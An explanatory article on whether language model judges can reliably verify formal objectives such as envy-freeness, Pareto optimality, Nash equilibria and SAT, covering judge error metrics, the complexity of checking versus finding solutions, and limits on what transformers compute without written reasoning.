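# Can language model judges reliably check formal objectives by reasoning in words?

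## What is a language model judge being asked to check?

A language model judge is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that someone asks for a verdict or score on someone else's output or conduct. It may review an essay, a computer program, a travel plan or the log of what another AI system did during a task. The criterion is often loose, such as whether a summary is clear or a reply is helpful. Sometimes it is exact, such as whether a school timetable ever puts one teacher in two rooms at the same hour, which anyone with the timetable can check. An exact criterion is called a formal objective because, given the full data, whether it is met does not depend on interpretation.

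Language model judges came into use for loose objectives. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to grade chat assistants on requests such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. Such requests have no reference answer, and the researchers thought it would be extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade the replies. Older automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how closely an output resembles a reference text, which helps little when two good answers may share hardly a phrase. Human raters could grade the replies, but they were slow and expensive. The researchers tried GPT-4 instead, and it matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), adds that a judge can adapt its criteria to the task and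 explain its verdict.

A judge may score one output alone (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or rank a longer list (listwise). These modes do not always agree. Li and colleagues point out that a judge can give one text a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the one it scored lower when it compares them side by side.

A formal objective leaves less room for error than a matter of taste. Agreement of 80% is respectable where people themselves disagree a fifth of the time, but a timetable either has a clash or doesn't, so the same figure means that one verdict in five is wrong. A plan that meets nineteen of its twenty constraints still fails, even though it reads almost exactly like one that meets all twenty. Clear wording and sensible-sounding reasons help a judge assess prose, but they are little help in finding the unmet constraint.

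### Judges that talk, judges that run code, and checkers

A verbal judge reaches its verdict only by generating text. It may list the constraints and add up the costs, but it generates each sum as text too, with no separate program to compute it. Engineers sometimes work around this limitation. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a judge scores newly written Python tools under instructions not to "mentally execute the code", which its developers consider unreliable. It looks instead for features visible in the code, such as unfinished branches or hard-coded limits.

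A judge with tools can run code to do the computation. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. At step $k$ the judge writes reasoning $r_k$ and code $c_k$, and an interpreter runs the code and returns a result $o_k$. All three go into the record that the judge reads before its next step, and the loop ends when the judge gives a verdict. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that a code execution tool raised a judge's agreement with the truth from below 42% to about 72% when the judge had to tell correct Python solutions from incorrect ones. More than a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. The model decides what to run and how to read the result, and it can get either wrong.

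A programmatic checker is a fixed program that computes from stated data whether the criterion holds, with no language model involved in the verdict. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training environments for language models, includes a Sudoku environment in which a program tests a filled grid against the rules of the game. Its developers didn't have to write a program that solves Sudoku. Given the same grid, such a checker returns the same verdict every time. Its weakness is that somebody must first turn the requirement from ordinary language into code or logic, a step known as formalisation, and supply the data in a form the program can read. A checker therefore can't start directly from an email thread in which two firms negotiate a contract, as a verbal judge can.

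### The objectives, in words and symbols

The simplest formal objective is constraint satisfaction. A problem has variables $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, each with a range of permitted values, and constraints $C_1, \dots, C_k$, each of which is true or false of $x$. A proposed $x$ is feasible if $C_j(x)$ is true for every $j$. A feasible $x$ may still be a poor solution. For example, a delivery route that reaches every customer before the deadline is feasible even if it is twice as long as it needs to be.

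Optimality adds a score $f$. If $F$ is the set of all feasible proposals, then $x$ in $F$ is optimal if $f(x) \ge f(y)$ for every $y$ in $F$. A judge of feasibility only has to consider $x$, but a claim that $x$ is optimal is about every feasible alternative, including those nobody has written down.

When several people have a stake, there may be no single score to maximise. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022) set out the standard notation in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*. Person $i$ attaches a value $v_i(S)$ to any bundle of goods $S$. In the simplest case, this value is the sum of the values of the goods in the bundle. An allocation $A = (A_1, \dots, A_n)$ gives each person $i$ a bundle $A_i$.

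An allocation is **envy-free** if nobody prefers another person's share to their own:

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j) \quad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

Each person measures both bundles by their own values, so what Ben thinks his share is worth doesn't affect whether Ana envies him.

An allocation is **Pareto optimal** if no available alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In symbols, there is no allocation $B$ with

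$$v_i(B_i) \ge v_i(A_i) \text{ for all } i \quad \text{and} \quad v_j(B_j) > v_j(A_j) \text{ for some } j.$$

If such a $B$ exists, it Pareto dominates $A$.

A **Nash equilibrium** belongs to games, where each player picks a strategy and everyone's payoff depends on all the picks. Let $s_i$ be player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ the strategies of everybody else, and $u_i$ player $i$'s payoff. The strategies form an equilibrium if no player gains by changing only their own:

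$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } t_i.$$

An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good result, though the two are easy to confuse. In an economic experiment, *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability*, two workers could each spend tokens to keep one unit of a machine running. In one version the machine needed both units, which gave the game two equilibria: both workers spend six tokens, or both spend nothing. Spending nothing is a poor outcome, but neither worker gains by being the only one to make an effort, so a judge would be wrong to reject it as wasteful.

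### Ana and Ben

A small example shows how two of these objectives differ. Ana and Ben must divide four items, and each assigns a total of ten points to the items according to how much they value them.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose Ana gets a and d, and Ben gets b and c. Ana values her own share at 4 + 1 = 5 and Ben's at 3 + 2 = 5. Ben values his own share at 4 + 1 = 5 and Ana's at 3 + 2 = 5. Neither prefers the other's share, so the division is fair in the sense of being envy-free. It also sounds fair, because each person gets their favourite item and exactly half of the total value by their own valuation.

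The division is not Pareto optimal. If Ana and Ben swap c and d, Ana holds a and c, worth 4 + 2 = 6, and Ben holds b and d, worth 4 + 2 = 6, so both gain. The swap is a witness, a single concrete item that settles the claim, and checking it takes two additions. Finding it takes more work, because only one of the sixteen ways to hand out the four items dominates their division.

The improved division is Pareto optimal, and a short argument can show this without a search. Giving every item to whoever values it more produces a total value of 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12, and no division can total more. The improved division also totals 12, so neither person can gain unless the other loses. Without such an argument, a judge has to rule out every alternative division, and the number of alternatives doubles with each extra item.

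*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with a more visible flaw. One person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25. The first person gets the first good, the second person gets the second, and nobody gets the third. Neither envies the other, but both value the good that was left over. In Ana and Ben's case, by contrast, nothing is left over and their totals are equal, so a judge that relies on such cues finds nothing wrong.

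A Pareto optimal allocation may not be fair either. If Ana gets all four items, the allocation is Pareto optimal, because any change would take away something she values. But Ben gets nothing and envies her. A judge asked about one property must not let the other affect its verdict.

### Scoring the judge

A judge produces a false positive when it accepts an output that fails the criterion, and a false negative when it rejects an output that meets it. Sensitivity is the share of outputs meeting the criterion that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of failing outputs that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that meet the criterion, and it matters most to someone about to act on an acceptance.

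Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can hide nearly everything about these errors. If 10 of 100 proposed divisions are Pareto optimal, a judge that rejects all 100 without reading them is 90% accurate.

Now take a judge that does some work. It accepts 90% of the Pareto optimal divisions and wrongly accepts 20% of the others. What its acceptances are worth depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that meet the criterion:

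| Pareto optimal, of 100 | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 81% | 33% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 85% | 82% | 0.70 |
| 90 | 81 | 2 | 89% | 98% | 0.53 |

The judge is the same in every row. Where good divisions are rare, two of every three that it accepts are bad, and on accuracy it loses to the judge that never reads. (Precision minus the base rate is the verifier gain, the improvement that comes from keeping only what the judge accepts. In the top row it is 23 points.)

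The last column is Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement between judge and truth, and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance from how often each of them says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judge that rejects everything has $p_o = p_e = 0.9$, so its kappa is 0.

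*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges and shows how much correcting for chance agreement can lower a score. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is labeled better, the small model Qwen 3 8B agreed with the labels 83% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.62. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. This range is wide enough that claims about language model judges need to name the model.

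Researchers disagree about whether kappa is the right correction. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that adjusting for chance makes sense when two raters of equal standing disagree, but is pointless when the truth is known. They also object that kappa changes with the base rate, as in the table above. They prefer Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the judge in the table, J is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 in every row.

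Their example counts flagged violations as positives. Of 1,000 responses, 83 break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of these and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy, about 90% to A's 85%, although it misses 36 violations to A's 20. A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. For formal objectives, where the truth is known by definition, their case against kappa looks right. But J weighs the two kinds of error equally, and overseers seldom do. If a missed violation wastes a few minutes and a false alarm halts a factory, B may be the better choice. It is safest to report sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, from which a reader can calculate the other measures.

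The same two error rates distort any score that a judge hands out in bulk. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The share that the judge calls correct will be, on average,

$$q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. By the formula, a system that is right 20% of the time scores 0.18 + 0.24 = 42%. Anyone who knows $q_0$ and $q_1$ can reverse the calculation to recover the 20%, so they are worth measuring. *SEQUOR* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark, shows how to measure them. It pairs 500 tasks with 500 constraints, has models write one answer that satisfies each constraint and one that violates it, and scores candidate judges separately on the two groups.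 Even after correction, a modest remaining bias can put the wrong system ahead when two are nearly tied, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

Asking the judge again is a poor substitute for any of this. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured answers because of their position in the prompt. Majority voting does little better when the samples share the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled one small judge five times per item and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

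### Four abilities that are easy to run together

A person who can define Pareto optimality correctly can usually recognise a case of it, and exams rely on this. A correct definition is weaker evidence that a language model can do the same, so it helps to distinguish four abilities: stating a definition, finding a solution, checking a proposed solution, and writing code that checks it.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested the first three on seven models. Their 32 concepts included Pareto optimality and Nash equilibrium. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had economics PhD students write true and false examples of the game theory concepts, half of each, and asked the models to tell which were which. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the error rate on these examples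 ran from 9% for DeepSeek-R1 to about 26% for Qwen2-VL, where guessing would give 50%. (The published rates are double these, because the scale sets guessing at 1.)

Producing an example was harder. One task asked for a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, and a program graded the result. Gemini 2.0 Flash misjudged only 18% of the students' examples but failed all of its construction tasks. Each model had only nine such tasks, and all seven models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. They still show that a score on one ability is a poor predictor of a score on another.

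Conversely, a model can fail to check answers to problems it can solve. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. The answers it was grading misled it even on elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked directly. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

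Some evidence supports the more familiar view that checking is easier. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard maths problems and then graded their own steps. They consistently graded a higher share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. But a grader that approves every step is right exactly as often as the steps are, so this result shows only that the models graded better than that. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust advantage for checking in factual recall, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training, and cites other work in which generation has the advantage.

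Writing a checker is a different task again, because the writer does no arithmetic but must state the condition exactly. For Ana and Ben, the program is a few lines long. It goes through the sixteen divisions, computes both people's values for each, and reports any that dominates the proposed division. A small mistake in the condition can go unnoticed. Suppose the code looks for a division that makes *everyone* strictly better off, when the definition requires only that one person gains and nobody loses. The code still returns the correct verdict for Ana and Ben, because the swap happens to help them both. But it fails on the three goods in Hosseini and Khanna's example. Giving the unused good to the first person raises her value from 45 to 80 and leaves the other's at 40, and no division raises both, so the faulty program would certify the wasteful division as Pareto optimal.

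## How much work does it take to check each kind of objective?

Anyone can check a filled Sudoku grid by looking for a repeated digit in each of its 27 groups of nine cells (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes). They also need to compare the grid with the printed clues, because a valid grid that changes a clue solves a different puzzle. The check takes the same effort however hard the puzzle was to solve.

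Satisfiability, or SAT, is a more general problem with the same property. A SAT formula has variables that are each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". An assignment gives every variable a value, and satisfies the formula if at least one part of each clause is true. Checking an assignment takes one pass over the clauses. When every clause has exactly three parts, the problem is called 3-SAT. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, point out that Sudoku and many scheduling and packing problems translate into this form.

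The opposite claim, that a formula has no satisfying assignment, is about every assignment at once. With 75 variables there are $2^{75}$ of them, or about $4 \times 10^{22}$. A single satisfying assignment would be a witness against the claim, but no single assignment could confirm it. Sometimes a short argument can. Suppose the formula includes these four clauses:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
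- not x or not y

Whatever y is, the first two clauses force x to be true and the last two force it to be false. The formula therefore has no solution, regardless of the other 73 variables.

| Claim | To confirm it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A filled Sudoku is correct | Inspect 27 groups and the clues | One repeated digit or altered clue |
| An assignment satisfies a formula | Find a true part in every clause | One clause with no true part |
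| A division among $n$ people is envy-free | Make $n(n-1)$ comparisons | One person who prefers another's share |
| Strategies form a Nash equilibrium | Try each player's alternatives, one player at a time | One change that benefits the player who makes it |
| A division is Pareto optimal | Rule out every other division | One division that dominates it |
| A formula has no solution | Rule out every assignment | One satisfying assignment |

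Every false claim in the table has a witness against it, so we can always ask a judge that rejects a claim to produce one, and a second reader can check it quickly. In the last two rows, a judge that accepts a claim can't offer anything as quick to check unless it also has a short proof.

Claims that a solution is the best one belong with the last two rows. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Nobody knows an efficient way to check that a given tour is the shortest, although a single shorter tour is enough to refute the claim. Some cases may still have a short proof. Every tour uses two roads at each city, so no tour can be shorter than half the sum of the lengths of each city's two shortest roads. A tour of exactly that length must be optimal,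 but most shortest tours are longer.

### Ana and Ben again

Checking envy-freeness takes two comparisons for Ana and Ben, one for each person. For ten people it takes 90, which is tedious but not difficult.

Whether a division is Pareto optimal depends on all 16 ways of dividing the four items. The swap of c and d is enough to show that the original division is not Pareto optimal. To confirm that the improved division, in which Ana holds a and c, is Pareto optimal, a judge can compare it with the other 15 or use the short proof that a division with the largest total value is Pareto optimal. The proof takes only four comparisons, one per item, to check that each item is with the person who values it more.

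The gap between the two methods widens quickly. With three people and ten items, the short proof takes ten steps when it applies, while an exhaustive search covers $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible divisions. A program can check them all in a moment, but a verbal judge that spent ten words on each would write nearly 600,000 words. Sampling doesn't solve this, because if only one alternative dominates the proposal, a judge that tries 1,000 at random has less than a 2% chance of finding it.

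This proof applies only to divisions that reach the largest total. If Ana gets all four items, the total is 10 instead of 12, yet the division is Pareto optimal. Weights extend the proof to this case. If each of Ana's points counts three times, the items are worth 12, 9, 6 and 3 to her, and 3, 4, 1 and 2 to Ben. Every item is now with the person who has the higher weighted value, so the weighted total is as large as possible. Any division that helped one of them without hurting the other would need a larger weighted total, so no such division exists. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) proves the general rule that a division is Pareto optimal if there are positive weights $\lambda_i$ such that each item $o$ goes to a person $i$ with the highest $\lambda_i v_i(o)$. A program can decide whether suitable weights exist in time proportional to $nm(n+m)$, for $n$ people and $m$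 items.

Some Pareto optimal divisions have no such weights. In one, Ana gets only a, worth 4 to her, and Ben gets the rest, worth 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 to him. None of the other 15 divisions dominates this one. But Ana's weight would have to be at least three quarters of Ben's to justify giving her a, and at most half of Ben's to justify giving him c.

Weights fail here because a coin toss between two divisions beats the division in question. If Ana gets c on heads and both a and c on tails, she averages 4 points and Ben averages 7.5. No lottery can beat a division that maximises a positively weighted sum, so weights can't certify a division that a lottery beats. When lotteries are allowed as outcomes, every Pareto optimal lottery maximises some positively weighted sum, as Caragiannis, Hansen and Rathi (2023) note in *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries*. Ana and Ben have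 seven Pareto optimal divisions, and weights certify five of them. For the other two, a judge needs a different argument or the full search.

### The Pareto check in general

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by their witnesses. A question is in the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a witness that a program can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in coNP if there is such a witness whenever the answer is no. For example, "does this formula have a solution?" is in NP, and "is this division Pareto optimal?" is in coNP. A question is complete for its class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other question in the class. Nobody has found a fast method for any complete question in either class, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP problem.

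*On the complexity of efficiency and envy-freeness in fair division* (2009) proved that checking whether a given division is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete, even when each person values a set of goods at the sum of their individual values. *Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems* (2008) had already proved this, and noted that researchers already knew it for more complicated values, where holding certain items together can change their worth.

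Checking whether a division is Pareto optimal is hard even with two people. Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*, using cases like the following. Suppose Carla owns a painting and Dev owns four coins. The painting is worth 11 to Carla and 11.5 to Dev, and both value the coins at 3, 5, 6 and 8, a total of 22. If Carla trades the painting for the coins worth 3 and 8, she still has 11, while Dev rises from 22 to 5 + 6 + 11.5 = 22.5, so the original division was not Pareto optimal.

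Now suppose the coins are worth 1, 5, 7 and 9, which also total 22. No selection of them adds up to 11, so Carla would need coins worth at least 12 in exchange for the painting. That would leave Dev with at most 10 + 11.5 = 21.5, so he would refuse. This time the original division is Pareto optimal. The answer depends on whether the coins can be split into two halves of equal value, which is the NP-complete problem PARTITION. The two cases look alike, so a judge has to do the sums to tell them apart.

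Checking whether a proposed division is Pareto optimal is harder than finding a Pareto optimal division, contrary to the usual expectation, because giving each item to whoever values it most produces one. Finding one is also hard when the parties already own things and nobody may end up worse off than before. Aziz and colleagues show that a fast method for this task would also give a fast check. The method would treat the division being checked as what the parties already own. If anyone's value rises, that division was not Pareto optimal, and if nobody's does, it was.

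These results concern the worst case, and Aziz and colleagues identify several easier ones. When there are few people and the values are small whole numbers, a program can list the achievable combinations of total values instead of every division. Two people can divide 50 items in about $10^{15}$ ways, but if each of them spreads 100 whole points over the items, there are at most 101 × 101 = 10,201 different pairs of totals. The check is also fast when each person values each item more than all the items they rank below it combined, because the program then only has to look for a cycle of trades. There is also a fast method when everyone uses only the same two values, such as 1 for "useful" and 0 for "not useful". With three values, the problem is hard again if the number of people is unlimited.

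Checking can become harder when the values of items don't simply add up, as with a pair of gloves that are worth little apart. Bu and Tao (2026) show in *Fair and Efficient Allocations* that even checking whether a division has the largest possible total is then coNP-complete, and the item-by-item proof no longer works. They also study whether any division is both envy-free and Pareto optimal, which an overseer might ask after a disappointing negotiation. This question has two layers because it asks whether there is a division that no alternative dominates. In the general case it belongs to $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than both NP and coNP. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Simultaneously Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Items Across Multiple Dimensions*, consider items with several attributes, such as a server's memory and bandwidth, and find that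 the check is hard even with a single attribute.

If every Pareto optimal division had a short proof of its optimality, NP would equal coNP, which according to Goldberg complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP. So some Pareto optimal divisions probably have no short proof of any kind. If a judge always gives a paragraph of reasons for accepting, then for some of these divisions its reasons don't show that the division is Pareto optimal.

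### Checking an equilibrium

Checking a Nash equilibrium also requires considering alternatives, but far fewer, because only one player changes strategy at a time. In this example game, Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No single cell is an equilibrium. From Top-Left, Column would switch to Right, Row would then switch to Bottom, Column would switch back to Left, and Row would switch back to Top. Any equilibrium of this game must therefore be mixed, meaning that the players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

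Suppose someone proposes that both players mix half and half. The check goes like this:

1. Each cell comes up a quarter of the time, so Row earns (4 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1.25 on average, and Column earns (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.
2. Hold Column's mix fixed. If Row always plays Top, Row earns 4 half the time, an average of 2. Always playing Bottom earns 0.5.
3. Hold Row's mix fixed. Column earns 0.5 from Left and 0.5 from Right.
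4. Column can't gain, but Row can gain 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 by switching to Top. The proposal is not an equilibrium.

The judge only has to check alternatives that are pure strategies. A mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it combines, so it can never exceed the highest of them.

In the true equilibrium, Column plays Left with some probability $q$. Row earns $4q$ from Top and $1 - q$ from Bottom, and is willing to mix only if these are equal, so $q = 1/5$. Row must play Top half the time, because otherwise Column would not be willing to mix. Most people find it surprising that Row's large payoff of 4 changes how Column plays but not how Row plays.

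The payoffs are also a poor guide to whether a proposal is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, Row earns 0.8 and Column earns 0.5. The rejected proposal gave Row 1.25 and Column the same 0.5, so it Pareto dominates the equilibrium. A judge that favored the proposal with better payoffs would get this case wrong.

The gain found in step 4 leads to a useful measure. For strategies $s$, player $i$'s best gain from changing alone is

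$$g_i(s) = \max_{t_i} u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s).$$

**Exploitability** is the sum of these gains over all players. Some researchers use the average gain instead, so a reported figure needs its definition. Exploitability is zero exactly when $s$ is an equilibrium. For the half-and-half proposal, it is 0.75 + 0 = 0.75. If someone rounds Column's probability of Left from one fifth to one quarter, Top earns Row 1, Bottom earns 0.75 and the half-and-half mix earns 0.875, so exploitability is 0.125. A strict judge has to reject both proposals, but the second is a much smaller mistake. Exploitability also depends on the units of payoff, so multiplying every payoff by ten would make both figures ten times as large.

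In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy. The rounded answer qualifies for any $\varepsilon$ of 0.125 or more, so a request to check an "approximate equilibrium" isn't a formal objective until someone specifies $\varepsilon$.

### Finding an equilibrium is harder than checking one

To check a proposed equilibrium in a two-player game where each player has a hundred strategies, a checker has to compute 200 average payoffs and compare them with what the players earn now. Finding an equilibrium seems much harder. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that this task is complete for the class PPAD even with two players.

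PPAD contains search problems whose solutions must exist for a particular combinatorial reason. Goldberg explains this with a maze that has a single entrance. The maze must contain a dead end or a fork, since otherwise it would be one path that never stops. An explorer who reaches a dead end can recognise it immediately, but reaching one may take far too long if the maze is astronomically large and the explorer can look at only one spot at a time. Similarly, Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and anyone given one can check it, but no known method finds one quickly in every game.

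This difficulty should not be called NP-completeness. NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. The question becomes NP-complete when it asks whether some equilibrium gives a player at least a given payoff. Checking whether a proposal is an equilibrium is therefore much easier for a judge than checking whether it is the best equilibrium for Row.

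Finding an equilibrium is still hard when an approximate one is enough. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes how hardness results for exact equilibria were extended to approximate ones. One result rules out a fast general method, under suitable assumptions, even for some fixed approximation error $\varepsilon$.

Approximation helps more with checking, particularly when there are many players. If 30 players have two strategies each, there are $2^{30}$ combinations of choices, more than a billion, each with its own payoffs. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) describes a game in which an exact check must look at essentially all of them, because changing one payoff in one combination would break the equilibrium. A checker that tolerates small errors can instead sample the other players' choices and estimate how well each player's alternatives do.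 The number of samples it needs grows only moderately with the number of players.

All of this assumes that the strategies can be listed. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) considers games whose players are language models. A strategy in these games is a way of responding to any prompt or conversation history, so nobody can list the alternatives, and even measuring the payoff of one set of strategies may require long interactions. The researchers make the problem manageable by letting each model choose only how much weight to give the views of various human groups. They can compute equilibria in this restricted game, but the calculation doesn't show whether a model could gain by using a strategy outside it.

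### What changed for SAT in October 2026

Older accounts of these problems often state that 3-SAT takes exponential time. That was the content of the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, according to which there is some $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses:

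$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \, 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, found by one of the company's internal models. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, so they can establish the harder claim that a formula has no solution, which is true when the count is zero.

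Many results about the hardness of other problems relied on the hypothesis. They have lost that support, though Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true. The refutation doesn't affect P versus NP, and the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers that add up to a target. Carla and Dev's coins are a case of Subset Sum, so their Pareto check doesn't get any faster.

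The algorithm doesn't help anyone check a real formula, either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the approach will never beat the solvers people already use.

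Those solvers do far better than the worst case suggests. Most use conflict-driven clause learning, in which the program guesses a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and, when it reaches a contradiction, records a new clause that rules out every assignment that would fail for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues used one such solver, MiniSat, to label 1,600 random 3-SAT formulas, each with 75 variables and so about $4 \times 10^{22}$ possible assignments. The effort depended heavily on the ratio of clauses to variables and peaked near 4.26, where a random formula is about as likely to have a solution as not. A solution is easy to find when there are many fewer clauses, and a contradiction turns up early when there are many more.

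## Why might a model that knows the definition still give the wrong verdict?

Suppose a judge defines Pareto optimality correctly but then approves Ana and Ben's original division, which swapping c and d would improve. It may have answered without enough computation to compare the sixteen divisions, or compared them and made a mistake. It may also have approved the division because it sounds fair, or checked for envy and then failed to check for Pareto optimality. Researchers have some evidence for each explanation, and the remedies differ. For example, letting the judge reason for longer makes up for a lack of computation, but it may not stop the judge from approving whatever sounds right.

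### What a model can compute before it answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model adds the token to the text and runs again. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, so a longer text adds parallel computation but no layers. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous one, the model can't finish a long enough calculation in one pass.

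Written reasoning gets round this, because each new token lets a later pass build on an earlier one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much it adds for an input of length $n$:

| Steps of written reasoning | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
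| About $\log n$ | Little more: only problems that a program can solve with very little memory |
| About $n$ | Anything that requires tracking which of a fixed set of states a process is in |
| A fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the class P, the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$ |

The results in the last two rows are for slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Whether the extra steps let transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't depends on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

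In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how trained models perform without their written reasoning. One task resembles tracking five cups through a series of shuffles to say where each ends up. Small transformers that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle solved the task at every length tested. When the researchers erased this text just before the answer, the same models did no better than guessing among the 60 possible arrangements. On two sets of competition maths problems, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

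If a prompt asks a judge to give a score before its reasons, and the model does no hidden reasoning beforehand, the reasons cannot affect the score.

Many checks don't in theory need step-by-step computation. A circuit of fixed depth can test all the clauses of a formula at once, and it can add up a list of numbers, so a single pass could check whether a division is envy-free. Actual models fall far short of this. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up several numbers and give their sum without writing anything first. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six numbers. The theoretical limits of a single pass don't explain these failures, because a single pass can compute such a sum.

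### Is there a complexity above which models can't verify?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, estimate that a transformer performs about $N^2 d$ operations on an input of $N$ tokens, each represented by a list of $d$ numbers, whatever the input asks for. They combine this with the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that some problems solvable in a larger number of steps can't be solved in a much smaller one. They conclude that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more than $N^2 d$ steps, and that a second model can't check the first one's answer either. Their example is checking whether a tour of 20 cities is the shortest possible, which means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes.

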